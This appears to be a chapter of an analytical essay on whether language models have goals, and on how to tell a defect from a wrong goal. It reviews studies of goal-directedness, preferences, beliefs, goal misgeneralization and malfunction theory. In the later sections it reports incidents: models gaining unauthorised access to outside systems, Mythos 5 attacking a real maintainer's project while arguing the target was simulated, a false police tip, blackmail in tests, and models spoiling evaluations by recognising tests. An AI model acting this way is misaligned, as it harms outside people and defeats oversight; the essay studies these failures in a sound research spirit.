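A model that fails at a task may lack the ability or may not be directing its ability at the task. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separated the two by testing a model on the parts of a task first. They then calculated how well it would do on the whole task if it used those abilities fully, and defined goal-directedness as

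GD = (actual score − random score) / (full-ability score − random score)

In one task, the model is given up to five blocks and has to build the tallest tower it can from two of them. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm high, and each measurement is slightly off, so measuring every block several times helps. With five blocks, a tower of two random blocks averages 15 cm, and a tower of the two tallest averages 17.5 cm. Suppose a model measures single blocks well enough to build towers averaging 17.4 cm, but its towers average only 16.8 cm. Its goal-directedness is then (16.8 − 15) / (17.4 − 15) = 0.75.

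Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in early 2025, and most scored below 1, the score for a model that fully uses its abilities toward a given goal. Every model measured a block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block more than once, then measured each one only once. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made it do worse.

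The models ranked in roughly the same order on each task, which suggests a fairly stable trait. But the ranking was not closely related to ability, so these results give no reason to expect more capable models to be automatically more devoted to their tasks. The results are also old, and the "persistence" Anthropic reported in 2026 is the opposite problem.

A low score on the tower task can be explained by treating the model as an agent or as an artifact. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained the models to keep their output short and finish promptly. One can call this a second goal that competes with building the tower, or a habit that training instilled for other purposes. We can't determine which from the scores, because the task measures only how fully a model pursues the goal in the prompt.

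Models do much less when the prompt contains no goal. *Read and Ignore* (November 2026) left agents to direct themselves, some in public-service settings and some with no context. The agents produced something or set themselves a task in 19% of the open-ended runs with context and 16% of those without. When given material to look at, they read and reflected more but did not act more.

In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) had five models choose their own goals in a game about brewing potions. On each of 144 turns, the player picks one of six potions and guesses its recipe. The 175 people who had played it explored the potions gradually, and their approaches varied from person to person. Most models either found one recipe that worked and kept repeating it or did surprisingly badly, and runs of the same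 model were much alike. Today's models seem far better at adopting a goal they are given than at choosing one themselves.

### Preferences on paper

Language models may have preferences that no user gave them. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) listed 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and repeatedly asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer. If a model answered at random, one in four sets of three outcomes would form a cycle, in which the model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. For the largest models, the rate was below 1%.

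Mazeika and colleagues then gave each outcome x an average value μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), chosen to fit the model's answers to the formula

P(model picks x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ converts a distance into a probability. If x has an average value of 1, y has 0, and both variances are 0.5, the model should pick x about 84% of the time. The formula fitted larger models better. In free-form questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-valued option over 60% of the time. Some of the values were alarming. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

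Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems emerge in language models and become more coherent with scale. If so, stronger models should increasingly behave like agents with goals of their own, including some that nobody intended.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested this on cases just outside the original list. They rewrote outcomes in seven versions, from least to most attractive, and compared each version with the same 30 other statements. A model that prefers a free museum to a new car park should not switch to the car park if the museum also opens in the evenings. Across 16 model set-ups, only 59.5% of the seven-step comparisons had no reversals, although the models ranked the versions themselves correctly 97% of the time.

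Larger models did not reliably score higher. With reasoning on, GPT-5.4 scored 59% and the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini scored 74%. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, scored 60% without reasoning. Turning on reasoning raised scores from 25% to 58% for the smallest GPT-5.4 model but lowered them from 80% to 71% for another company's model.

The test is strict in that a single small dip counts as a failure, even though most of the curves rose overall. It is also lenient, because a flat curve passes, so a model that didn't respond to the improvements at all would get a perfect score. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 80%, and its average curve was notably flat. The results do undermine the claim that coherence comes with scale, but the 59.5% figure does not measure the share of a model's values that are real.

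Even perfectly coherent stated preferences would not be goals unless they affected what the model did. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) looked for that effect in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They worked out what each of seven models preferred, and could predict 94% of its further choices. Then they asked each model for essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the work won a competition. Judges who did not know about the promise compared the results.

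When prompts promised that good work would lead to a particular outcome, models did better work for outcomes they ranked high than for ones they ranked low 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. The models could do better, because directly asking them to do well produced the better piece 77% of the time. They also registered the promised outcome, since their work got worse when the prize would fund something plainly harmful.

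A defender of Mazeika and colleagues could answer that people also write equally good essays for causes they like a little and causes they like a lot. A model's preferences might affect whom it helps or what it refuses instead of how well it writes, but this would have to be demonstrated for each kind of behaviour. *Utility Engineering* shows that a model gives orderly answers to questions about outcomes, but such answers are weak evidence of what it will work for. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (July 2026) found models' investment choices coherent about economic content, such as risk and return, but treats whether irrelevant features of the question affect those choices as a separate matter. It also leaves open whether the preferences survive when a model deliberates.

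### Beliefs

The evidence that language models have beliefs is stronger. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave models cases in which a patient might have kidney disease, a player might be the villain in the party game Werewolf, or an experiment might have either of two outcomes. They asked 16 questions about each case, some for a probability and others for a decision, such as whether to test the patient if missing the disease is twice as bad as testing needlessly.

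If a model has a belief about whether a patient is ill, one probability should explain all its answers. A model that thinks there is a 25% chance of disease should order a test when told to order one if the chance is above 20%, but not when the threshold is 33%. It should also accept a bet that wins four points if the patient is ill and loses one otherwise, but refuse the bet if it wins only two. Smolin and Wilder estimated this probability from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others. For the strongest models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order between 80% and 95% of the time. Weaker models were much less predictable, and often changed their decision when the same problem was worded as a bet, which the strongest models hardly did.

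So stronger models should be easier to predict from their beliefs, and Dennett's intentional stance should work better on them. It doesn't follow that they have goals of their own, because most of the rewards and penalties came from the prompt. A hospital instrument that estimates a patient's risk and compares it with a threshold set by the staff would pass the same test. Few people would call it an agent, though they might well say it "thinks" the patient is ill.

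### Consistent and inconsistent errors

An agent with the wrong goal should fail in the same direction every time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested for this by giving models the same task at least 30 times and splitting the errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter. Suppose a question has four possible answers. One model gives the same wrong answer every time, so all its error is bias. Another gives the right answer 40% of the time and each wrong one 20% of the time. Under squared error, a wrong answer counts as 2, so this model's error averages 1.2. Of that, 0.48 is squared bias and 0.72 is variance, so 60% of its error comes from inconsistency.

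Hägele and colleagues applied this to science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the inconsistent share of its errors became. The effect of model size depended on task difficulty. In one family of models, the errors of larger models were more consistent on easy questions but less consistent on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. They also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards a target. As these networks grew, their ability to locate the target improved faster than their ability to keep a steady course towards it.

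Hägele and colleagues therefore expect that advanced AI will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents, and will less often pursue a wrong goal consistently. *Utility Engineering* predicts almost the reverse. The two are still strictly compatible, because *Utility Engineering* measured short answers about preferences, while Hägele and colleagues measured mistakes on tasks with known solutions. A model might rank outcomes consistently and still act incoherently over a hundred steps.

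The researchers point out an exception to this prediction. Their tasks had clear right answers, and they did not think the training had rewarded the wrong thing. When training does reward the wrong thing, they worry that the consistent part of the error will dominate in capable models, because a more capable model is better at doing what was rewarded. For example, a better-trained version of the library chatbot would agree with its users more reliably.

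Inconsistency between runs also does not show that any single run was aimless. Suppose a model that cannot open a web page stops, as it should, in 49 runs out of 50. In the other run, it breaks into the server in twenty steps, each dependent on the one before. If we score only whether it broke in, 98% of the error is variance, but to the server's owner the model would still look like an agent pursuing a goal. The bias-variance split mainly measures how often a model pursues a wrong goal, which is a separate question from how well it pursues that goal when it does.

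### Objections to reading goals from behaviour

Several critics doubt that behaviour can reveal goals, and Arghal and colleagues summarise two of their arguments, both from 2025. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that behavioural tests become unreliable when a goal is vague or incompletely specified, when the agent is uncertain, or when several agents interact. Bellot and colleagues proved that if an agent's picture of the world may differ from the real one, an observer cannot fully infer from its behaviour in familiar situations what it will do in new ones.

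In the mazes, for example, a model that walks to the goal square may be trying to reach the square, do what the user asked, or finish the conversation. These goals lead to different behaviour only if something changes, such as the user saying halfway through that reaching the square no longer matters. Researchers can therefore test for a goal by changing the situation, and removing the door did distinguish wanting the key from wanting to get past the door. But nobody can try every change in advance. A model with a bad goal might also behave well in a test because it recognises that it is being tested, which is one reason Arghal and colleagues want to look at the model's internal activity as well.

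That reply is limited as long as the probes can detect a map without showing that the model uses it. The transplants between programming languages are better evidence because they changed what the model did. So far, though, they have identified only the next step of a short program, not an aim that lasts for weeks. This may be enough for many engineering decisions. Someone deciding whether a coding assistant will overwrite a file needs to predict its next few steps, and two goals that would always lead to the same steps can be described the same way.

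Christopher Summerfield and colleagues raised a different objection in "Lessons from a Chimp" (2025). They argue that researchers studying scheming in AI, like those who tried to teach apes sign language in the 1960s and 1970s, rely too much on anecdotes, attribute human traits too readily, and lack a clear theory of what they are testing. In one anecdote from the ape research, the chimpanzee Washoe signed "water" and "bird" near a swan. She may have named a new animal, or merely signed for the water and then for the bird.

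The criticism applies with some force to incidents like the false tip in Philadelphia, which happened once and has several possible explanations. It applies less to experiments with a control, such as the maze without a door or the essays written for a disliked cause. Even as an anecdote, one well-documented break-in shows that a model can carry out such a sequence of actions, though not how often it would or why.

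### What would have the goal

Most of these studies attribute goals to the model, but any goals could belong to the weights, the persona or the scaffolded system. Whether a goal that appears under one prompt is likely to be present under the next depends on which of these has it.

If the goal is in the weights, it should appear under every prompt and in every character the model plays. This possibility most alarms people who think of AI as an agent, because changing the instructions would only hide the goal. Some tendencies are that widespread. Molinaro and colleagues found that different runs of a model chose potions in similar ways, and that telling two of the models about the human players, including that they were university students, made little difference. To show that a shared tendency is a goal, researchers would have to find the same preference directing different characters towards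 the same outcome in different tasks. The preferences that Zhou and Ackerman tested did not improve essays.

In "Role Play with Large Language Models" (2023), Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, and two colleagues assign goals to the characters a language model plays rather than to the model itself. They give the example of a chatbot playing twenty questions. A person would think of an object at the start and stick to it, but the chatbot need not have settled on one. If the user regenerates the final answer, the chatbot may name a different object that fits all the earlier replies. Similarly, they argue, the network can continue a conversation as many different characters and has no character of its own behind them.

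On this account, a goal lasts as long as the model plays the character that has it. A prompt that makes a helpful assistant play a threatened machine from a film may also give it that machine's goal of surviving, and another prompt may remove that goal. This fits Anthropic's suspicion that stories about evil AI contributed to Claude's blackmail in tests. The account is not very reassuring, because a model with access to email can send a real threat while playing a character.

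In 2026, Anthropic researchers proposed a more settled version, the persona selection model. In their view, a network learns to produce many characters during pretraining, and later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. The assistant's goals should then be fairly stable across ordinary prompts, since most address the same character, but less stable under prompts that push the model into a different role. Further training could also change them in unexpected ways. For example, Jan Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that a model trained to write insecure code without warning the user sometimes gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. The persona explanation is that this training made the model more likely to produce the kind of character who would do both.

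Recent evidence supports the view that ordinary assistants are stable. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (October 2026) repeatedly asked models the same questions and found that leading models rarely contradicted themselves. Models that researchers had retrained on narrow material, often to study misbehaviour, contradicted themselves frequently, even about AI safety. Shanahan's picture of many characters in one network seems to describe those retrained models better than the products people use. Because the retrained models are so inconsistent, each may be more like a damaged assistant than a consistently malicious one, and lessons from them may not carry over to other models.

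A model's beliefs seem to depend partly on its weights and partly on the conversation. Smolin and Wilder had a model reason about the same case several times, then asked it for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in its answers came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Two copies of the same model can therefore read the same notes and disagree about a patient because they reasoned differently.

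The coding experiments give a reason to take the third candidate, the scaffolded system, seriously. A language model has a limited number of layers, so it cannot carry an internal state forward through hundreds of tokens. Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that at each step it instead rereads the task from the prompt, compares it with the work done so far, and continues with what is left. When they altered what the attention heads read from the task description, the model switched to a different step in the middle of its code.

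If this holds for longer tasks, much of a working goal is in the text, and its stability depends on the software that manages the text (the scaffold). A scaffold that cuts the original request when shortening a long conversation may leave the model working towards something else. If the scaffold keeps a to-do list, the goal can survive a restart or even a switch to a competitor's model. Anyone who can write to the list can change the goal without changing the model's weights.

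A system that combines several models may not have a single set of beliefs with which to pursue a goal. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (2026) divided forecasting questions with mutually exclusive answers among several models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The combined forecasts were inconsistent in 98% of 268 cases, compared with 94% for a panel of weaker models, although the stronger models' inconsistencies were 39% smaller on average. Someone predicting what such a system will do may have to treat it more like a group whose members haven't shared their views than like one person with a plan.

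## Telling a defect from a wrong goal

When an AI system causes a problem, what to fix depends on the cause. Changing a few lines of code may be enough if the scaffold dropped the user's request halfway through a long job, but if training gave the model a goal that nobody wanted, the same change may only lead to a different problem. Engineers were classifying failures long before language models existed, and many of their methods work without referring to goals.

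### Dysfunction and misfunction

*On malfunctioning software* (Floridi, Fresco and Primiero, 2014) divides malfunctions into two kinds. One is dysfunction, in which an artifact does its job less reliably or less well than one can justifiably expect from things of its type. A car's starter motor with a few missing teeth dysfunctions because it sometimes fails to start the car. So does a cracked windscreen wiper that always leaves streaks. A single failure isn't enough to count as dysfunction, since a perfectly good anti-aircraft missile can miss.

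An artifact misfunctions when it does its job but also causes avoidable harm. Olympus recalled some film cameras that took good pictures but could overheat and burn the photographer. A whole type of product misfunctions only if using it typically has a side effect that gives people a reason not to use it, and a comparable product can do the same job without that side effect. The last condition excludes ordinary drawbacks. A petrol car that pollutes is working properly, because burning petrol always pollutes. But a cooker that scorches the kitchen floor misfunctions, because other cookers don't scorch the floor. These judgements can change, so pollution may start to count as a misfunction once clean cars are as cheap and convenient as petrol ones.

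Floridi and colleagues prefer to call requirements such as not burning anyone constraints on how a camera does its job, rather than part of its function. One could object that a camera's function is to take pictures without burning anyone, so the overheating camera fails at its function. They reply that such a description would never be complete, because it would also have to exclude smoke, bad smells, distracting noises and so on.

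The distinction affects the remedy. A dysfunction usually occurs in one copy, which the owner can have repaired, but if every copy overheats, the design is at fault and the manufacturer has to recall them all. One kind of malfunction can also cause the other. When a water heater misfunctions by leaking carbon monoxide, the cause is often a seal that dysfunctions.

Both terms apply easily to AI systems. A coding agent dysfunctions if it can't fix a simple error that its rivals can fix, and it misfunctions if it fixes the error but deletes the user's backups.

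### Whether software can malfunction

Floridi and colleagues argue that software itself can never dysfunction. A copy of a thing dysfunctions when it does its job worse than normal copies do. Physical copies can differ in this way because parts wear out or are made badly. Copies of a program are identical, so none can do its job worse than the others. If two copies behave differently, the hardware must be responsible.

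Floridi and colleagues give the example of a programmer who means to multiply two numbers but writes an addition sign. Given 3 and 4, every copy of the program returns 7 instead of 12. In their view, the program is adding correctly and the error is the programmer's. If the source code was right but a compiler (the software that translates code into machine instructions) garbled it, the fault is in the compiler, whose own errors are also design errors.

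Floridi and colleagues treat harmful side effects similarly. In 2008, an update to the online game *EVE Online* included a file with the same name as one the operating system needed to start up, and several thousand computers could no longer start. Every normal copy of the update had this effect, so by their account no individual copy was misfunctioning. They allow that a type of software can misfunction in a loose sense if a comparable program could do the same job without the side effect. But they doubt that this is a real malfunction, because it always results from a mistake in the design or the specification.

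Wybo Houkes, who helped develop the theory of use plans, and his colleague de Haas dispute this. In *Can't Software Malfunction?* (2025), they argue that the conclusion depends on two false assumptions: that software is self-contained, and that an engineer has complete control over the machine's behaviour through the software. Software has become too complex for any technique to find every fault reliably, and many people and processes are involved in creating and running it. A digital product's performance can therefore get worse without any hardware failure or design error. For example, a booking website may slow down after another company updates a service that the site relies on, although both companies' code does what its authors intended.

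They also object that if every failure not due to hardware is a design error, software engineers have broader responsibilities than the makers of other artifacts. Understanding Software's *Publication* (2025), a summary on the researchers' website, adds that there is generally no single clear answer to what failed, why, or who could have anticipated it.

The objection is even stronger for language models. The software that runs a model usually picks each token partly at random, so the same copy of the weights can succeed at a task once and fail at it the next time. Like the starter motor with missing teeth, a copy can be unreliable without differing from any other copy.

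### Where errors enter a trained model

Floridi and colleagues trace an artifact's errors to the stages of its production. Their example is a program that calculates factorials, such as 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24. Someone specifies what the program is for, defines what kind of number goes in and comes out, designs the algorithm, writes it in a programming language, and runs it on a machine with enough memory. Each stage can fail to carry out the one before it, as when the algorithm adds where it should multiply.

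For a language model, the choice of data and rewards and the training run take the place of designing and writing the algorithm.

| Stage | How an error can enter | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | People want something the system cannot provide | Software meant to detect criminality in faces |
| Written specification | The instructions leave out a case | A list of forbidden actions that omits forms |
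| Data and reward | They favour the wrong behaviour, or fit the wrong rule as well as the right one | Raters who prefer agreeable answers |
| Training run | The training software has a bug, or the random starting weights turn out badly | One run that comes out worse than others with the same settings |
| Weights | Something alters them after training | A compressed copy that makes more mistakes |
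| Scaffold | The surrounding software gives the model the wrong access or information | A test system that can reach the live internet by mistake |
| Hardware | A chip miscalculates | A faulty processor that corrupts some answers |

The scaffold example is real. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet.

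Training complicates the argument that software can't dysfunction, because the same training recipe can produce different networks. Suppose a developer trains a model five times with the same data and rewards but different random starting weights. If we treat the recipe as the type and each network as a copy, a network that does much worse than the other four dysfunctions in the strict sense. Comparing the networks also helps with diagnosis, because a fault in only one points to that run, whereas a fault in all five points to the data or the reward. Developers can rarely make this comparison for the largest models, which cost too much to train five times.

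When the library chatbot agreed that Sydney is the capital of Australia, its processors did the arithmetic correctly and its weights were the ones that training had produced. By the reasoning of Floridi and colleagues, the failure must be a design error, because the chatbot computed exactly what its weights specified, just as the faulty multiplication program added correctly. This conclusion is odd because nobody designed the circuit that made the chatbot agree, whereas somebody typed the wrong sign in the multiplication program.

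It is more accurate to say that the chatbot dysfunctions as a source of answers for libraries than to say that it has a design error. Whose mistake it was, if anyone's, is a separate question. People did design the rating process, and we can place the error there when we can name a better choice they could have made, such as paying the raters to check facts. That explanation is less convincing when every choice was reasonable given what anyone knew at the time, because "design error" then means only that the design turned out badly.

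The chatbot also had this fault before any reader mentioned Sydney. In *Malfunctioning Artifacts*, Toyoshima and Jansen distinguish having a malfunction from malfunctioning. A car with a fuel-soaked ignition plug has a malfunction even while it sits in the garage, but it is malfunctioning only when someone tries to start it. They leave software aside, but the distinction applies well to trained models, since testing before release is meant to find malfunctions that a model has but hasn't yet shown.

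### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known experiment on this problem used CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a program on automatically generated levels full of enemies and obstacles. The program's only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall.

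The researchers then put the coin in random places. The program still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. They called this failure goal misgeneralization, meaning that a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but appears to use them for a different goal. They contrasted it with capability failures, in which the program dies or gets stuck. It was not reward hacking either, because the reward was for exactly what the researchers wanted and the program now earned little of it.

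Their formal definition uses Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents and devices. A system has misgeneralized its goal if it earns little reward in the new situation and its behaviour is more probable under the agent description than under the device description. They tested this definition on a small grid. A policy that reliably walked to where the goal used to be had a 99.99% probability of being an agent, compared with about 7% for a policy that had memorised one route and got lost when its starting point moved. The calculation quickly becomes impractical for larger systems, so for CoinRun the word "goal" depends on the researchers' interpretation of what the program did.

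There are good reasons for that interpretation. The description "it wants to reach the right-hand end" is short and predicts most of the program's behaviour. The researchers also trained a program on mazes with a piece of cheese always in the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the program still went to that corner. The route to a corner often leads away from it for a while, so a program that simply moved up and right whenever it could would often get stuck. Langosco and colleagues add that the wrong goal may be more dangerous than incompetence, because a capable agent can use its abilities to cause arbitrarily bad outcomes.

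The same behaviour can also be described as reliance on a misleading cue. Moving right always led to the reward in training, just as asthma went with survival in the pneumonia records, so the program could get the reward without learning that the coin mattered. In another maze, the researchers trained a program to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem 89% of the time. The training fitted "go to yellow things" and "go to lines" equally well. An image classifier that had learned to go by colour instead of shape would have made the same mistake. Langosco and colleagues compare their results to classifiers that use unreliable features.

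Some of their further tests make it harder to say what goal the CoinRun program had. To find out whether it was heading for the end wall or just moving right, they made the wall passable. In all 114 cases in which the program reached the wall, it went straight through. But the program had two parts, one that chose the moves and one that estimated how much reward to expect, and the second gave its highest estimates when the player was at the wall. In 950 images from the game, whether a coin was visible made no significant difference to those estimates. So if the program had a goal, its moves suggest the goal was to go right, while its reward estimates suggest it was to reach the wall.

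Another program needed keys to open chests and was rewarded only for opening chests. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where almost every key was worth having. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures in the corner of the screen that showed the keys it had already collected. Chasing those pictures looks more like the frog snapping at a speck of dirt than like someone wanting keys.

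A better test of the CoinRun program would be a level where the only route to the right-hand end first leads a long way left. If the program's goal is to reach that end, it should turn back and take the route, but if it has only learned to keep moving right, it will stay pressed against an obstacle. Researchers could also block the usual route mid-game and see whether the program finds another.

Later work has mostly looked for ways to prevent the error. Langosco and colleagues had already found that placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that a program trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could find them anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a program generalised to the correct goal when trained with a method called ACE, in which it continues to learn on levels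 where the coin has moved but gets no information about rewards there.

More varied training would help with either a wrong goal or a misleading cue, so we can't infer from these successes which one the original program had. The distinction hardly matters for CoinRun, because the researchers knew which correlation to break, but it matters more when nobody knows what a system has learned. A misleading cue causes trouble in situations where it doesn't match the intended outcome, while a system with a wrong goal may also find ways around obstacles its owners set up.

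### Replaying an incident

In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, published an investigation of a much more serious failure, using similar methods. In July, during an AISI test of hacking ability, Claude Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs.

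Several of the causes were outside the weights. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards that normally limit the model's use for hacking were off. Cyber Daily reports that the tasks were misconfigured and had no apparent solution, which AISI said had pushed the models towards more transgressive solutions. AISI had not told the models to avoid manipulating people, and said it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction. An engineer checking each production stage would find errors in the specification and the scaffold without looking at the weights.

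During the attack, Mythos 5 described the people it was targeting as simulated characters in the test. If it sincerely believed this, the attack might have been an honest mistake. To find out what the model itself had contributed, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, took the summary of earlier work that the model relies on during long tasks, as it stood just before a key step in the attack. They added as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test and that the internet was real. Then they either let the model continue, with a simulator in place of the internet, or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the test.

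With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that continuing would be harmful and out of bounds. But when the researchers let it continue the task, it attacked in every run they observed, even with all 16 additions. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

So if the model's answers reflect what it believes, a mistaken belief can't be the whole explanation. Other models besides Mythos 5 had the same problem. Six of the seven models tested often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. However, the size of the gap depends on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models, all versions of Claude, showed clear evidence of a gap.

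Järviniemi and colleagues also read the models' reasoning. Depending on the model, explicit reasoning about harm appeared in only 11% to 57% of the runs that included an attack. Mythos 5 often gave bad arguments that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although human programmers use such assistants too. The researchers identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

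This one-sidedness is some of the best evidence for describing the model as an agent, since careless reasoning should sometimes err in the other direction. Järviniemi and colleagues say the evidence supports the hypothesis of "motivated reasoning", in which the model wrongly concludes that its way of completing the task is acceptable instead of weighing the evidence properly. On this reading, Mythos 5 gives too much weight to finishing the task.

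But they also suggest an explanation that fits the artifact description. Anthropic's alignment training may have generalised well to direct questions and less well to long, difficult tasks, so the model would give good answers about an attack and then carry it out. They could not assess this without detailed information about the training. It is also possible that the people in Mythos 5's training tasks were nearly always simulated, which would have made "this person is simulated" as reliable a guess as "the coin is on the right". That could explain the one-sided arguments, but not why the model kept attacking when it would have said the maintainer was real.

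Further replays could help separate these explanations. If the model attacks because it cares too much about finishing, it should stop attacking once it has the solution or an easy, legitimate way to get it, however long the task has been. If alignment training has less effect in long tasks, the model should attack less often in a short task with the same obstacle and the same reason to attack.

The explicit prohibition worked in 22 of 25 runs, so a better specification would probably have prevented most of the attacks. Järviniemi and colleagues note that such a rule would often be in the prompt, where it might have more effect than in a summary. Still, most people would not accept a machine tool that started one time in eight with its safety switch on.

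### Diagnosing the Philadelphia tip

In Philadelphia, Anthropic's test rig performed example tasks on web pages as intended, but it also sent the police a false tip. A rig that used saved copies of the pages could have done the same job without contacting anyone, so the rig misfunctioned under Floridi and colleagues' definition. The errors were in the specification, which did not forbid submitting forms, and in the scaffold, which could submit them to real websites.

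The model inside the rig may also have dysfunctioned. If Claude is supposed to be honest with people outside the task, the model failed to do that, as the seal fails in a water heater that leaks carbon monoxide. Changing the rig would prevent another tip from it, but wouldn't help a customer whose own software lets the same model fill in forms.

If we describe Claude as an agent, its goal was most plausibly to complete an example task. Anthropic had given it that goal, so it is misleading to say that it pursued the wrong one. If anything was wrong with its motives, it cared too little about whether a real person would read what it wrote. Whether we describe Claude as an artifact or as an agent, a constraint seems to have been missing. The two descriptions differ on whether Anthropic needed to write that constraint down or Claude should have observed it without being told.

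The method from the AISI investigation could test this. Researchers could restart the model from just before the submission, with a simulated website, and change one thing at a time:

- If they add a rule against submitting forms and the model stops, the missing instruction is a sufficient explanation. If it looks for an email address instead, it is trying to get the tip delivered.
- If they replace the police page with a bakery's order form and the model invents a cake order just as readily, it was probably producing sample text to suit the page.
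- If they tell it that a detective will read the tip and it submits it anyway, while saying when asked that this would mislead the police, it has the same gap between words and actions as Mythos 5.

Until someone runs such tests, the artifact description explains more of what happened. Anthropic itself thinks Claude was only producing example content, which doesn't require a hidden motive, and the gaps in the setup are documented.

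### When misalignment is just a bug

Some definitions of alignment would count all these failures as misalignment. AISI (2026) defines alignment as "whether an AI model reliably acts as intended", which includes respecting the limits people give it. That definition is useful for an institute that wants to catch every kind of failure, but it does little to distinguish one kind from another.

In a hypothetical case, seven cars crash on an icy road out of a ski resort, and a navigation app sends other drivers onto a small county road that can carry 400 vehicles an hour. The app has a limit to prevent overcrowding, but it applies the limit to each crash separately, so it can send 7 × 400 = 2,800 vehicles an hour. The county road has no phone reception, so the app never detects the jam and keeps sending cars. Thousands of vehicles take the road, and hundreds of people spend the night in the snow.

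The app didn't act as intended, but it did not have the wrong goal. It searched for quick routes, which is what its users wanted, and it would have chosen another road if it had detected the jam. Each component did roughly what its programmers had asked, and the fault was in how the components worked together. A system can therefore search for the best way to reach the right goal and still do harm because of an ordinary bug. Retraining the app to give more weight to drivers' interests would not help if it still counted the crashes separately.

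Many cases that involve a wrong goal also look like bugs to engineers who verify computer chips and driverless cars. Suppose a medical AI learns to be careful whenever a doctor is watching, because doctors were present for the most severe cases in its training data. It then cuts corners with a severely ill patient when no doctor is there. This is the CoinRun problem again, and testers can find it without deciding whether the system "wants" to impress doctors, by independently varying how ill the patient is and whether a doctor is present.

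These engineers make an exception for strategic deception, in which a system has a hidden aim and adapts its behaviour to what its testers can see. An ordinary bug does not change because someone is looking for it. If a model misbehaves in 1% of situations, the chance that 300 randomly chosen tests all miss the problem is 0.99^300, or about 5%. If the model also recognises 95% of tests and behaves well in those, each test has only a 0.05% chance of revealing the problem, and the chance that all 300 miss it rises to about 86%. If the model recognises every test, more tests won't help.

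The exception is justified as a point about detection, but it doesn't show that deception has a different kind of cause. A badly chosen reward could produce a deceptive model as easily as it produces an agreeable one, and the developer would still have to correct the reward. A model can also spoil a test without a hidden aim if it has learned to be careful in situations that look artificial, as the medical AI learned to be careful around doctors. Järviniemi and colleagues saw no attacks from Claude Opus 5.5 in their replays, but they think this may be partly because it more often reasoned that it might be in an alignment test. They left GPT-6 Astra out of the replays because it was too aware of being in a simulation for them to trust the results.

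Motivated reasoning is hard to classify as either a defect or a wrong goal. Mythos 5 may not have been trying to deceive anyone when it argued that the maintainer was simulated, but its arguments could still mislead someone who checked its reasoning for signs of bad intent. Järviniemi and colleagues point to a separate incident that Anthropic had analysed, in which the company's monitoring would probably not have flagged what Mythos 5 did, because the model's invalid reasoning would have made it seem justified.

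## Writing down what a model should do

Anthropic's list of forbidden actions left out web forms, and AISI had not told its models to avoid manipulating people. In both cases, someone had to decide afterwards whether the model should have avoided the action without being told. A specification is supposed to settle such questions in advance. It can state which output each input requires, an objective to pursue within limits, or the values a system should act on. In practice, the same system can need all three, although a table of outputs seems to suit an artifact and an objective or a set of values seems to suit an agent.

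### Specifying a refund assistant

Suppose an online shop that sells kitchen goods wants a language model to handle refunds. It could begin with a table of required outputs.

| The customer's case | What the assistant does |
|---|---|
| Unused item, delivered at most 30 days ago | Refunds the price when the item comes back |
| Item arrived broken, customer sends a photo within 30 days | Refunds the price at once |
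| Anything else | Declines and links to the complaints form |

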